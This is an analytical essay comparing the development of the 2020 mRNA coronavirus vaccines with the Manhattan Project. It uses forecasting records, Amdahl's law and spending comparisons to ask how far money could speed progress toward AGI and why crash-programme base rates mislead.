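Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the sequence of their vaccine, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. It was a strand of mRNA that would make a person's own cells produce the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, so that the immune system could learn to recognise it. The rest of the year looked like this:

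| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists release the genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH fix their vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives it | 65 |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed | 125 |
| 27 July | Moderna starts its large efficacy trial | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces its first efficacy result | 303 |
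| 16 November | Moderna reports 94.5 per cent efficacy | 310 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 326 |
| 11 December | United States authorises the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use | 335 |

Moderna designed the vaccine in two of those days. The company and its partners spent the next 63 preparing for the first injection and the remaining 245, almost four-fifths of the total, testing the vaccine in people before Moderna could report that it worked. Wallace-Wells (2020), in *We Had the Vaccine the Whole Time*, pointed out how early the design was finished, but in January nobody knew whether it would protect anyone.

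For the bomb, by contrast, Los Alamos waited years for factories to make enough plutonium and uranium, and the decisive test took seconds. Money could build more factories, but it could not make vaccine trial volunteers catch a disease sooner.

Earlier vaccines had taken far longer, usually 10 to 15 years according to Jacobson (2020) in PolitiFact. The fastest had been the mumps vaccine, which took four years from the collection of virus samples to licensing in 1967. Barney Graham, deputy director of the US government's Vaccine Research Center, told Discover that he had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years. The human papillomavirus vaccine took 26 years and the rotavirus vaccine took 25. AVAC, an HIV prevention advocacy group, published a graphic showing a COVID-19 vaccine arriving in May 2036 on a conventional timeline.

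The comparison with mumps needs correcting because American regulators gave the mumps vaccine a full licence, but in December 2020 gave Pfizer's coronavirus vaccine only an emergency authorisation. Its full licence came in August 2021, nineteen months after the genome. The coronavirus vaccine was more than four times as fast as the old record if measured from genome to emergency use, but about two and a half times as fast if both vaccines are measured from sample to full licence.

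### What forecasters expected in the spring of 2020

In February 2020 Anthony Fauci, head of the US government's institute for infectious diseases, said that a vaccine would be available in 12 to 18 months. Many specialists were sceptical, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*. Paul Offit, co-inventor of the rotavirus vaccine, called 18 months "a very, very, very optimistic timeline" in The National Interest's *Why A Coronavirus Vaccine May Be Years Away*. Experts who spoke to the trade journalist Bernarda Tundzhay thought 12 to 18 months unrealistic and suggested 18 to 24. At the end of April, Thompson (2020) wrote in the New York Times article *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* that a vaccine "probably won't arrive any time soon", noting that clinical trials almost never succeed and that the record for developing a vaccine was four years.

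Some of the doubt came from the failure to develop an HIV vaccine. *A coronavirus vaccine in 18 months?* (Paton, 2020) describes how Michael Kinch, as a young researcher in the late 1980s, wanted to design one but moved on to something else because dozens of well-funded laboratories were already working on it and success seemed close. Thirty years and 30 million deaths later, there was still no vaccine. When the US health secretary Margaret Heckler announced the cause of AIDS in 1984, she said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years (*How Long Will It Take Until There's a Vaccine?*, The Nation).

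Other experts agreed with Fauci. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports a May survey of more than 1,000 virus researchers, most of whom thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months. Analysts at the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, used a model built from expert interviews to estimate a 50 per cent chance of an approved vaccine by the end of April 2021.

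Good Judgment, a company that pays people with strong forecasting records to estimate probabilities, made the most useful forecasts to check. It asked when enough approved vaccine for 25 million people would have been distributed in the United States. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that on 25 May the company's forecasters gave a 9 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of March 2021, 34 per cent by the end of September and 63 per cent by the end of March 2022. A week earlier they had been more pessimistic, giving a 51 per cent chance that it would take until April 2022 or later. GAO found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, two months before the end-of-March date to which the forecasters had given a 9 per cent chance. That was enough for about 32 million people at two doses each.

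Specialists did little better. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 28 vaccine experts, with a median of 25 years' experience, in late June and early July 2020. They thought a vaccine would be available to the general public in the summer of 2021 at roughly the earliest, and that it might take until 2022. American adults of any age could get one by the middle of April 2021. Fauci's estimate of 12 to 18 months fits general availability well, and was too long only for the emergency authorisation, which came after ten months.

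Good Judgment's forecasters raised their probability for the end of March 2021 from 5 per cent in the spring to 49 per cent in August, 70 in September and 98 in December, according to two essays in the online magazine UnHerd by a forecaster who had been more optimistic. In the first essay the writer defended such swings, since a vaccine becomes more likely with each trial it passes. That is right, so the swing alone doesn't show that the early forecasts were bad. Events that good forecasters put at 5 per cent should still happen one time in twenty. After the first vaccines arrived, though, the same writer argued in UnHerd that the early numbers had been too low because forecasters had anchored on the average time for vaccines in "peacetime" and had listened to experts who were trying to manage expectations.

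### Why the record misled them

The ten-year base rate for vaccine development is based on vaccines that companies developed under earlier conditions, most of which changed at once in 2020.

The first change was in what researchers already knew. Graham, who had never seen a vaccine take less than about 20 years, helped make this one quick. In 2013 his group had found how to lock a protein of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious illness in infants, into the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which is the shape the immune system most needs to recognize. He and his collaborators later did the same for the spike protein of MERS, a coronavirus that appeared in 2012, by changing two of the protein's building blocks. Moderna and Pfizer both used that change. Scientists had also spent decades learning how to make mRNA survive in the body without setting off a harmful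 reaction. Companies could reuse safety evidence too, and one told GAO that it had already done more than ten animal toxicology studies on the technology behind its vaccine and saw no need to repeat them.

The sceptics knew about mRNA, and it was part of the reason for their doubts. In April 2020 National Geographic pointed out that the technology had never produced a working vaccine for any human disease. Thirty years of research could have meant either that mRNA was nearly ready or that it didn't work.

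The second change was the order of the steps. Vaccine developers test safety in a small group (phase 1), then safety and dosage in a few hundred people (phase 2), and then protection against disease in thousands (phase 3). They usually wait between phases, partly because each costs more than the last and they don't want to pay for a phase 3 trial of a vaccine that will fail. In 2020 every Warp Speed company that began phase 3 did so before finishing phase 1. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing its phase 2 data before going on, but this time it took three weeks. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials, and one didn't take the time to find the smallest dose that would work, accepting that it might be giving people more than they needed.

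All six companies in the programme still tested their vaccines on a small group before a large one, and the two authorisations were based on about two months of follow-up after the second dose. The US government had mainly removed the financial reason for waiting.

It did the same for factories, since any doses of a failed vaccine would be the government's loss. The idea of producing early was not peculiar to Washington. In *Disease X ver1.0*, a team in Queensland, Australia, described a plan it had drawn up in early March to begin full-scale manufacturing during the trials. (The team abandoned its vaccine in December because it made some volunteers test falsely positive for HIV.)

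The last change was the pandemic itself. A phase 3 trial can't finish until enough volunteers have fallen ill. Moderna gave its vaccine to half of about 30,000 volunteers and a dummy injection to the other half. By mid-November 95 of them had caught COVID-19 with symptoms, 90 in the dummy group and 5 in the vaccine group. The efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevented:

$$1 - \frac{5}{90} \approx 0.94$$

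or 94 per cent, close to the 94.5 that the company reported after allowing for how long it had followed each person. If the virus had been a tenth as common where the volunteers lived, Moderna would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. In the spring this was a real worry, because a successful lockdown could have ruined the trials.

The writer in UnHerd also noted that most patients clear the coronavirus from their bodies, which suggests that a vaccine can teach the immune system to do so, and that the virus mutates fairly slowly. Neither is true of HIV. Researchers knew both facts about the coronavirus by March 2020, so a forecaster could have excluded HIV from the reference class without hindsight.

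Several other features of the class had changed too, but it would be unfair to say that the experts should have seen it. Kane and colleagues' respondents gave a 40 per cent chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, which may have been sensible. Of the six vaccines that Warp Speed publicly backed, two had authorisation by the end of January 2021, and the one from Sanofi and GSK had not started phase 3. Heckler's 1984 forecast shows the risk of discarding the base rate because a problem is urgent and the scientists are confident.

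Forecasters could have asked why vaccines used to take so long to develop, and which of those causes no longer applied. Their estimates would then have been well below ten years, though probably not as low as eleven months. Kokotajlo asked the same question about flight.

### When the clock starts

The vaccines took eleven months if counted from the publication of the virus's genome, and about 31 years if counted from 1990, when researchers injected mRNA into the muscles of mice and found that the mice made the protein it encoded. The bomb's development time also depends on the starting date chosen.

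| Project | Starting point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, to the Trinity test in July 1945 | Szilard thinks of the chain reaction, September 1933 | 11 years 10 months |
| Atomic bomb | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission, December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| Atomic bomb | Groves takes command, September 1942 | 2 years 10 months |
| Vaccine, to US emergency authorisation in December 2020 | First mRNA experiments in mice, 1990 | about 31 years |
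| Vaccine | Graham's group locks the RSV protein into shape, 2013 | about 7 years |
| Vaccine | Chinese scientists release the genome, January 2020 | 11 months |
| Vaccine | US government announces Warp Speed, May 2020 | 7 months |

The vaccine was about five times as fast as the bomb if we count from the start of the government's crash programme (7 months against 34), but the bomb was nearly five times as fast as the vaccine if we count from the scientific discovery. Both are honest comparisons based on correct dates.

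One remedy is to match starting points by how much remained unknown. By that test, Groves's appointment in September 1942 and the launch of Warp Speed in May 2020 are a poor match. Nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction when Groves was appointed, but Moderna had already injected its finished design into volunteers when Warp Speed began. Gross and Sampat suggest that the release of the genome was perhaps the equivalent of the Tizard Mission, a visit in the autumn of 1940 on which British scientists shared their military technology with the Americans. Both events gave researchers the information they needed to start in earnest. The bomb took nearly five years from the time of the mission. But the most important item the British brought was a device for radar, so the comparison suits American war research as a whole better than it suits the bomb.

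AI has at least four plausible starting points. The field took its name at a summer workshop in 1956. In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics chips won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded many researchers that large networks worked. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which could do many tasks from a written instruction or a few examples. For each start, the third and fourth columns below give the year AI would have reached its goal if it had taken as long as the bomb did after the discovery of fission, or as long as the vaccine did after the mouse experiments.

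| AI's starting point | Time elapsed by December 2026 | Goal reached at the bomb's pace | Goal reached at the mRNA vaccine's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the founding workshop | 70 years | 1963 | 1987 |
| 2012, the image-recognition contest | 14 years | 2019 | 2043 |
| 2017, the transformer | 9½ years | 2024 | 2048 |
| 2020, GPT-3 | 6½ years | end of 2026 | 2051 |

The dates run from 1963 to 2051 and differ only in which two events were chosen. The table is still of some use, because four of the eight dates have passed without a system that meets the strict definition of AGI, which rules out those pairings. An enthusiast would choose the GPT-3 row at the bomb's pace, which gives a date of this month. Anyone who accepts Greg Brockman's claim that the era of AGI has begun could call it a success. But nobody had singled out that pairing in 2020, and with eight pairings, one was quite likely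 to land near the present.

AI's row also has no end date. The bomb and the vaccines each have a date on which they worked, but the elapsed time for AI is only a minimum. The comparison therefore makes AI look quick unless readers remember that its elapsed time is still growing.

### What changed between 1942 and 2020, and what applies to AI

Operation Warp Speed was a deliberate copy of the Manhattan Project. On 9 February 2020 the White House adviser Peter Navarro wrote a memo calling for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines, with several candidates developed at once and funding that could shift to whichever did best. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, call the vaccine programme the most successful part of the American response to the pandemic. Like the Manhattan Project, it pursued several approaches at once and built factories before anyone knew which would work. In 1942 the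 Americans planned pilot plants for five ways of producing bomb material, and by early 1943 two had failed. Warp Speed backed three types of vaccine so that a fault in one type would not make them all fail.

So the method transferred across 75 years. The conditions around it did not all transfer, and they bear on AI to different degrees.

The wartime research agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, mostly relied on existing basic science because there was no time to do more. Fission was an exception, and the agency had to pay universities to work out the basic physics first. The makers of the 2020 vaccines needed no such stage. AI developers are in between, with working designs but no theory of what is still missing. If what remains is mostly engineering, the vaccines are the better guide to pace. If it includes an idea that nobody has had, the bomb is the better guide,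 though the effort could also go on for decades without success, as the search for an HIV vaccine has.

Better tools make the same problem easier, which is a reason to distrust any duration from the 1940s as a guide to later projects. The Los Alamos physicists had punched cards, while Moderna designed its vaccine from a genetic sequence that arrived over the internet, without needing to grow the virus. In AI the tools also improve during the project, because AI helps to build its successors, whereas a vaccine doesn't help anyone design the next one.

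Groves had no regulator to satisfy. During the war the American medical research committee tested treatments on prisoners, which raised ethical objections even then. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, in place of a phase 3 trial, to save months. Nobody ran such a trial before the first vaccines came out. The public of 2020 would accept a large financial risk for the sake of speed but very little extra risk to volunteers, so the trials had to wait for participants to catch the virus in ordinary life. AI companies seldom need a regulator's permission to train or release a model, so they can't save time as Warp Speed did when a six-month review was cut to three weeks.

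The cost of delay was easier to count in 2020 than in the race with Germany for the atomic bomb. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, whom Gross and Sampat (2021) cite, put the pandemic's total cost to the United States through 2021 at $16 trillion, an average of more than $20 billion a day. At that rate, Warp Speed's first $13 billion would have paid for itself by ending the pandemic one day sooner. Gross and Sampat's *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* argues that in such a crisis a government should lean towards spending too much, and should pay for duplicate efforts that would be wasteful in ordinary times. The vaccine makers would not have taken most of those risks with their own money, but the big AI companies already do, ordering chips and buildings years before they know how good the next model will be. A government that copied Warp Speed for AI would therefore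 add less than it did in 2020.

Even the same agency, with the same urgency and often the same scientists, had failures. The effort to make penicillin synthetically cost a great deal and did not succeed during the war, although growing it from mould did. The search for a better malaria drug produced chloroquine, but too late for the troops. People remember the bomb, radar and penicillin, so a reference class of crash programmes drawn from memory will contain too few that failed or came too late.

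Gross and Sampat also warn that the Manhattan Project's approach suits only some problems. The project had a single customer, the army, which wanted one thing. In 2020 there was no equivalent of Operation Warp Speed for tests, treatments or school safety, and nobody was in charge of finding the gaps. Stricter definitions of AGI require competence at everything at once, which sounds more like the wartime agency's list of dozens of problems than like building a bomb.

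AI and vaccines differ most clearly in testing. A developer can check a new model on thousands of programming or mathematics problems in hours, and can discard it and try again the same week. Moderna had one attempt, which took 245 days. Fast testing is probably one reason AI has advanced so quickly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in those fields is a poor guide to progress in work that a computer can't check. For example, testing whether an AI system can run a building site well will take about as long as putting up the building.

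Construction is slow for AI, as it was for the bomb. The US energy department's plan for data centres on its 16 sites allowed two years and eight months, close to the time between Groves's appointment and Trinity. The vaccine programme had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Staff at one vaccine plant told GAO that supplies were taking 4 to 12 weeks to arrive instead of a week or less, and the government had to give 18 supply contracts priority over other customers' orders. The vaccines were shown to work sooner than almost anyone expected, but production fell behind the programme's target. By the end of January 2021, companies had delivered about a third of the 200 million doses due by the end of March.

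These slow steps also limit how much AI could have sped up the vaccines. Moderna took two days to design its vaccine, so a system that could do it in a second would have saved only those two days.

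## What spending can speed up

In most large projects, as in the vaccine effort of 2020, more money speeds up some of the work but not all of it. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are mostly calling for more spending, so it matters how much of the remaining work money would speed up.

### What the bomb cost, and what AI costs

The American bomb programme spent $1.83 billion between the discovery of fission and the end of August 1945, by Ord's count, or about three-quarters of one per cent of a year's GDP. The early committee got through only $15 million of that in three years. Just over half went out in 1944 alone, when spending peaked at about 0.4 per cent of GDP. Roughly two-thirds of the money paid for building plants and one-third for running them. (Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress,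 gives a total of $2.2 billion because she counts up to 1946.)

The Manhattan Project's cost was modest for a country at war. It equalled nine days of American war spending, and the armed forces spent nearly three times as much on clothing. The workforce peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, not counting several thousand soldiers, which was about one American worker in 500. The same share today would be roughly 340,000 people. Conditions were bad and people kept leaving, so around 500,000 worked on the bomb at some point.

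The bill was also five times what Roosevelt had expected. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, guessed $400 million when he asked for the full programme in December 1942. That was a far larger overrun than the 45 per cent average for the rail projects Flyvbjerg studied. Secrecy protected the bomb project in a way few later projects have enjoyed. Officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check".

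Comparisons put the Apollo moon programme, the other usual benchmark, at either 0.4 or 0.8 per cent of GDP in its peak year, mostly because they differ in scope. Stine gets 0.4 by counting only the money for Apollo, $3.0 billion in 1966. Berg and Ho use 0.8, the share that went to NASA as a whole. CBS News' *Apollo 11* puts NASA at roughly 4.4 per cent of the federal budget that year, twice Stine's share for Apollo alone. Some difference in accounting remains, because Stine's own figure for NASA's budget, $4.5 billion, would be only about 0.6 per cent of GDP. Estimates of the programme's total cost also differ in scope. Stine cites $19.4 billion, while Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, gets $28 billion by including the robotic missions and the Gemini flights that prepared the way.

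Estimates of AI spending vary for similar reasons. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which they expected in June to reach $755 billion in 2026. That total is worldwide and includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. The same companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026) uses American national accounts and counts business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells, whatever its purpose. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a narrower figure, covering data-centre construction, networking equipment and the part of computer purchases above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) projects American spending up to 2032, assuming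 builders complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by then. The railway and highway figures below are also his, taken from The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

| Spending | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak year, 1944 | 0.4% |
| Apollo alone | Peak year, 1966 | 0.4% |
| NASA as a whole | Peak year, 1966 | 0.8% |
| Highways | Average, 1956–1973 | 1.1% |
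| Railways | Average, 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| AI data centres, hardware and networking (Epoch AI) | First quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| Five companies' capital spending (Wachter and Wachter) | Forecast for 2026 | 2.4% |
| Computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells (Klein) | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
| AI buildout (Van Nieuwerburgh) | Projected average, 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

Klein's measure averaged 1.3 per cent from 2009 to 2024, so the boom accounts for only about 1.2 percentage points of his 2.5 per cent. That increase is still three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, which was 0.4 per cent. Today, 0.4 per cent of GDP is about $125 billion, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each plan to spend more than that in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

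In both cases, most of the money went to facilities and equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for buildings and power. But all the Manhattan Project's money went toward one product, while the AI companies duplicate one another's work and use much of their equipment to run existing models for paying customers.

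The five companies also have to earn the money back. In 2026 their capital spending will for the first time exceed the cash their businesses generate, reaching 113 per cent of it according to The Irish Times. The rest comes from borrowing, leases and outside investors. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match the spending. The AI effort is several times larger than the Manhattan Project relative to the economy, but investors could end it by withholding money. Groves did not depend on investors or revenue to pay for his factories.

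### Why nobody could have bought a bomb in 1932

Whether so much money speeds anything up depends on the state of the problem when the money arrives. In their 2020 paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell whether AGI was one Manhattan Project away. They imagined the American government deciding in 1932 to spend 4 per cent of GDP, or even 40, on the military uses of nuclear physics, and thought it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935.

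When James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, Leo Szilard had not yet thought of the chain reaction, and nobody knew that uranium could split or that uranium-235 existed. A government with unlimited money could have built accelerators and hired more physicists, one of whom might have discovered fission a little early. But it could not have ordered an isotope separation plant, because there was no known reason to want one. By 1942 physicists had divided the task of building a bomb into problems that different teams could attack at the same time, such as separating isotopes, building a reactor and working the metal.

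Levin and Maas call such a division a roadmap. They also borrow the term "surface area" for the number of people who can usefully work on a problem at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few very good thinkers making one discovery after another, and hiring thousands more people hardly helps. As theory improves, the surface area grows, until a government could finish the job within a few years by spending a huge amount. They call the period when this is possible the runway, and the attempt a sprint. They roughly define a sprint as shortening a project of more than a decade to about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo.

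The bomb's timetable fits this account fairly well. Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942, the month Fermi's pile in Chicago first ran, and the programme then spent more than 100 times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. But the 1942 roadmap was less complete than Levin and Maas suggest. They list explosive lenses among its sub-problems, yet the planners did not know they would need lenses until the plutonium gun proved unworkable in 1944. A sprint can apparently begin with an incomplete roadmap if there are spare people and alternative routes to the goal.

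Levin and Maas considered three possible situations for AI in 2020. They thought the most likely was that a runway would come but had not come yet, because researchers were still missing some basic ideas about intelligence. The second was that AI was already on the runway, and a system like GPT-3 mainly needed to be far bigger, with more text and compute. The third was that there would never be a runway. AI would keep improving without any clear plan until a single cheap discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, let people turn existing machines into AGI almost at once. In that case, a huge budget would be of little use at any stage.

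They thought the third situation would be surprising, because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors all needed large-scale engineering. But these projects are famous for being large, so the list would leave out technologies that came from one cheap idea, however common they are.

To choose between the other two, Levin and Maas looked at what well-informed people were doing. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for AGI, and none had secured billions of dollars a year, though Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each had a research budget above $10 billion and could have paid that much. There were no credible rumours of a secret government project. Levin and Maas concluded that the field had probably not reached the runway.

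Six years later, the second situation looks much more plausible than they allowed. Companies made the models far bigger and changed how they trained them, and the models went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures. That is good evidence that the runway had begun, at least for those abilities, but weaker evidence that the same runway leads to AI that beats the best people at everything.

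### How much faster a hundredfold budget goes

Levin and Maas don't quantify surface area, but Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, can be used to do so. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors achieves little if part of the program must run in sequence. The same reasoning applies to adding people and money to a project.

Suppose that a project would take one unit of time with its present resources. People can share out a fraction *f* of the work, and the remaining 1 − *f* must happen in order. If the resources grow *s* times, the shared part takes *f*/*s* and the rest takes as long as before. The project therefore speeds up by a factor of

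$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If people can divide up 80 per cent of the work, 100 times the resources would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Nearly all the remaining time goes on the 20 per cent that nobody can divide.

| Share of the work that people can share out | 10 times the resources | 100 times the resources | Unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 times faster | 2 times faster |
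| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Finishing ten years of work in three and a half would require a speed-up of about 2.9. With ten times the resources, a project could do this if about 72 per cent of its work could be divided among people. With 100 times the resources, it would still need to divide about 66 per cent. Finding a way to divide the work can therefore help more than a much larger budget, and a project that can divide only half its work could not reach that speed-up with any budget.

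The formula overstates the effect of spending in one respect, because it assumes that the work divides perfectly and that the new people are as good as the old ones. Levin and Maas note that doubling the number of researchers with doctorates does not double the number of discoveries. The Manhattan Project faced a stricter limit, since the supply of first-rate physicists was almost fixed.

The formula is too pessimistic in another respect, because *f* can change. Managers can sometimes overlap steps they used to do in sequence, as the vaccine companies did with their trials. A discovery can also open up work that nobody could have divided before. There is no sensible value of *f* for the physics of 1932, because the formula requires a list of tasks and nobody could have written one.

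### What a national AI project could have bought

In July 2025 Berg and Ho used two methods to estimate that an American national project could train a model with about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, or arithmetic operations, by the end of 2027. That was about 10,000 times their figure for GPT-4 and about 500 times the largest training run at the time.

One route starts from money. They took NASA's peak share of GDP, 0.8 per cent, which came to $244 billion a year, and assumed that the project would spend it for three years. A fifth would go on things other than hardware. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, performs about 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second for each dollar of its cost, and they expected that figure to improve by 30 per cent a year. They then assumed a training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), chips that achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed, and a less precise form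 of arithmetic that doubles the speed:

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

The other estimate starts from chips. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected from Nvidia's sales that buyers would add about $230 billion worth a year. Together these would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> floating-point operations in 100 days. The headline figure lies between the two estimates.

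The chips would draw about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to direct enough of that capacity to one place. Berg and Ho estimated that the generators would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips. An earlier Epoch AI study found that power stations above 3 gigawatts usually take about five years to build, so this step depends heavily on the government's help.

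Berg and Ho warned that a government might start such a project only in a crisis over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips. They added that buying so many chips at once would push up their price. They also noted that a company can't jump straight to a run thousands of times larger, because its engineers first have to try out each increase in scale on smaller runs, one after another. They suggested that this was partly why GPT-4.5 had taken longer and needed more people than expected. In the formula's terms, their estimate covers buying chips, which money speeds up very well, but mostly leaves out the serial work of learning to use them.

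If OpenAI's scaling curve held that far, 10,000 times as much compute would cut a language model's prediction error by about 37 per cent. The curve does not show what the model could do with that improvement.

Companies have since supplied the money without a government project. Wachter and Wachter forecast that the five big companies will spend about three times Berg and Ho's $244 billion in 2026, although that includes a great deal besides AI chips. A government would therefore add much less today than it could have in 2020. The compute for GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million, which Levin and Maas noted was less than the cost of one F-35 fighter's missiles and its pilot's helmet. One hundred times that would have been $1.2 billion, or about a month's spending on the F-35 programme.

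Levin and Maas defined a sprint as ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, beyond the means of any private company. Ten times Amazon's planned spending for 2026 would be $2.2 trillion, about 7 per cent of American GDP. If the government doubled the five companies' budgets instead, it would have to spend another 2.4 per cent of GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. The formula gives a speed-up of only 1.7 from that doubling if 80 per cent of the work can be shared out.

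The companies could still pool their computing. Berg and Ho estimated that this would make the largest project four to five times bigger and bring the largest training runs forward by about a year, even if nobody spent more. But it would end the competition between the companies and the separate attempts that come with it.

Builders have shown that money can greatly shorten some construction. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when people in the industry would have thought 16 months impressive. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But the companies are also reaching physical limits. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering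 data-centre capacity, Fitzgerald notes. Klein describes graphics chips and memory as scarce. When supplies are short, spending more mostly raises prices.

### Expensive programmes that fell short

In the 1980s, two governments funded attempts to build something like AGI. Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason by logic and do many steps at once. The project spent about $400 million and produced working machines, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers were improving so quickly. The American defence research agency DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $100 million a year. Its planned products included a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Levin and Maas say its goal was what people would now call AGI, and they think DARPA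 wrongly believed it was on the runway.

Both programmes backed rules and logic more than learning from data. Better methods would not have made them succeed, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power than any budget could have bought in 1985. The chip industry took another thirty years to supply it, without any government sprint, because each generation of factories had to follow the one before.

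American engineers who tried to build a nuclear-powered aircraft ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground. They also flew a bomber carrying a working reactor, although the reactor did not power the plane. But shielding the crew from radiation made any useful aircraft extremely heavy. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion. A nuclear-powered aircraft was physically possible, but by then long-range missiles did its job better.

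After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States spent heavily on energy research, but with a much vaguer aim than Apollo's. From 1975 to 1980 the yearly budget averaged $7 billion in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average. By 2008 the total had reached $118 billion, compared with $98 billion for Apollo and $22 billion for the Manhattan Project. Stine reports that most people nevertheless consider the energy programme less successful. Apollo had one goal, whereas the energy programme had to make supplies more secure, lower prices and protect the environment, and these goals sometimes conflicted. It also had to produce things that private customers would buy. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support fuel projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

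AI companies also need customers, but they are in a better position than the fuel makers because they can sell each unfinished version of their product. A bomb or a moon rocket is worth nothing until it is finished.

The war on cancer, which President Nixon launched in 1971, is harder to classify. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, and by that standard it failed. Wellerstein thinks that verdict may be unfair, because doctors can now treat many cancers and researchers learned a great deal. Cancer is also hundreds of diseases, so the war was never going to be won on a single day. An effort to build AGI could end similarly.

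Fusion research has received public money for decades, but never in a short, intensive push. Its largest project, the international reactor ITER in France, was expected in 2020 to cost just under $2 billion a year during construction. Levin and Maas put an effort the size of the Manhattan Project at about $80 billion a year, forty times as much. Fusion shows how long a problem can remain unsolved under steady funding, but nobody knows whether forty times the money would have solved it.

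### Remembering the bomb and forgetting the aircraft

People seldom mention these programmes when they call for a new Manhattan Project. Wellerstein found such a call almost every week in 2013, for causes including solar power, AIDS, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Another cause was cancer, although the United States had already been fighting a "war on cancer" for four decades.

Remembering successes more readily than failures can distort a base rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that governments have run 20 crash programmes and five succeeded, a rate of 25 per cent. If people remember all five successes but only three of the 15 failures, the success rate among the programmes they remember is 63 per cent. A forecast based on those eight programmes would be two and a half times too high, even though nobody had lied.

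Adding the six failures above to the bomb and Apollo gives two successes in eight, but that isn't a proper base rate either, because the six were chosen because someone found them disappointing. A fair sample would select programmes by a rule that doesn't depend on their outcomes, such as including every government technology programme above a certain share of GDP.

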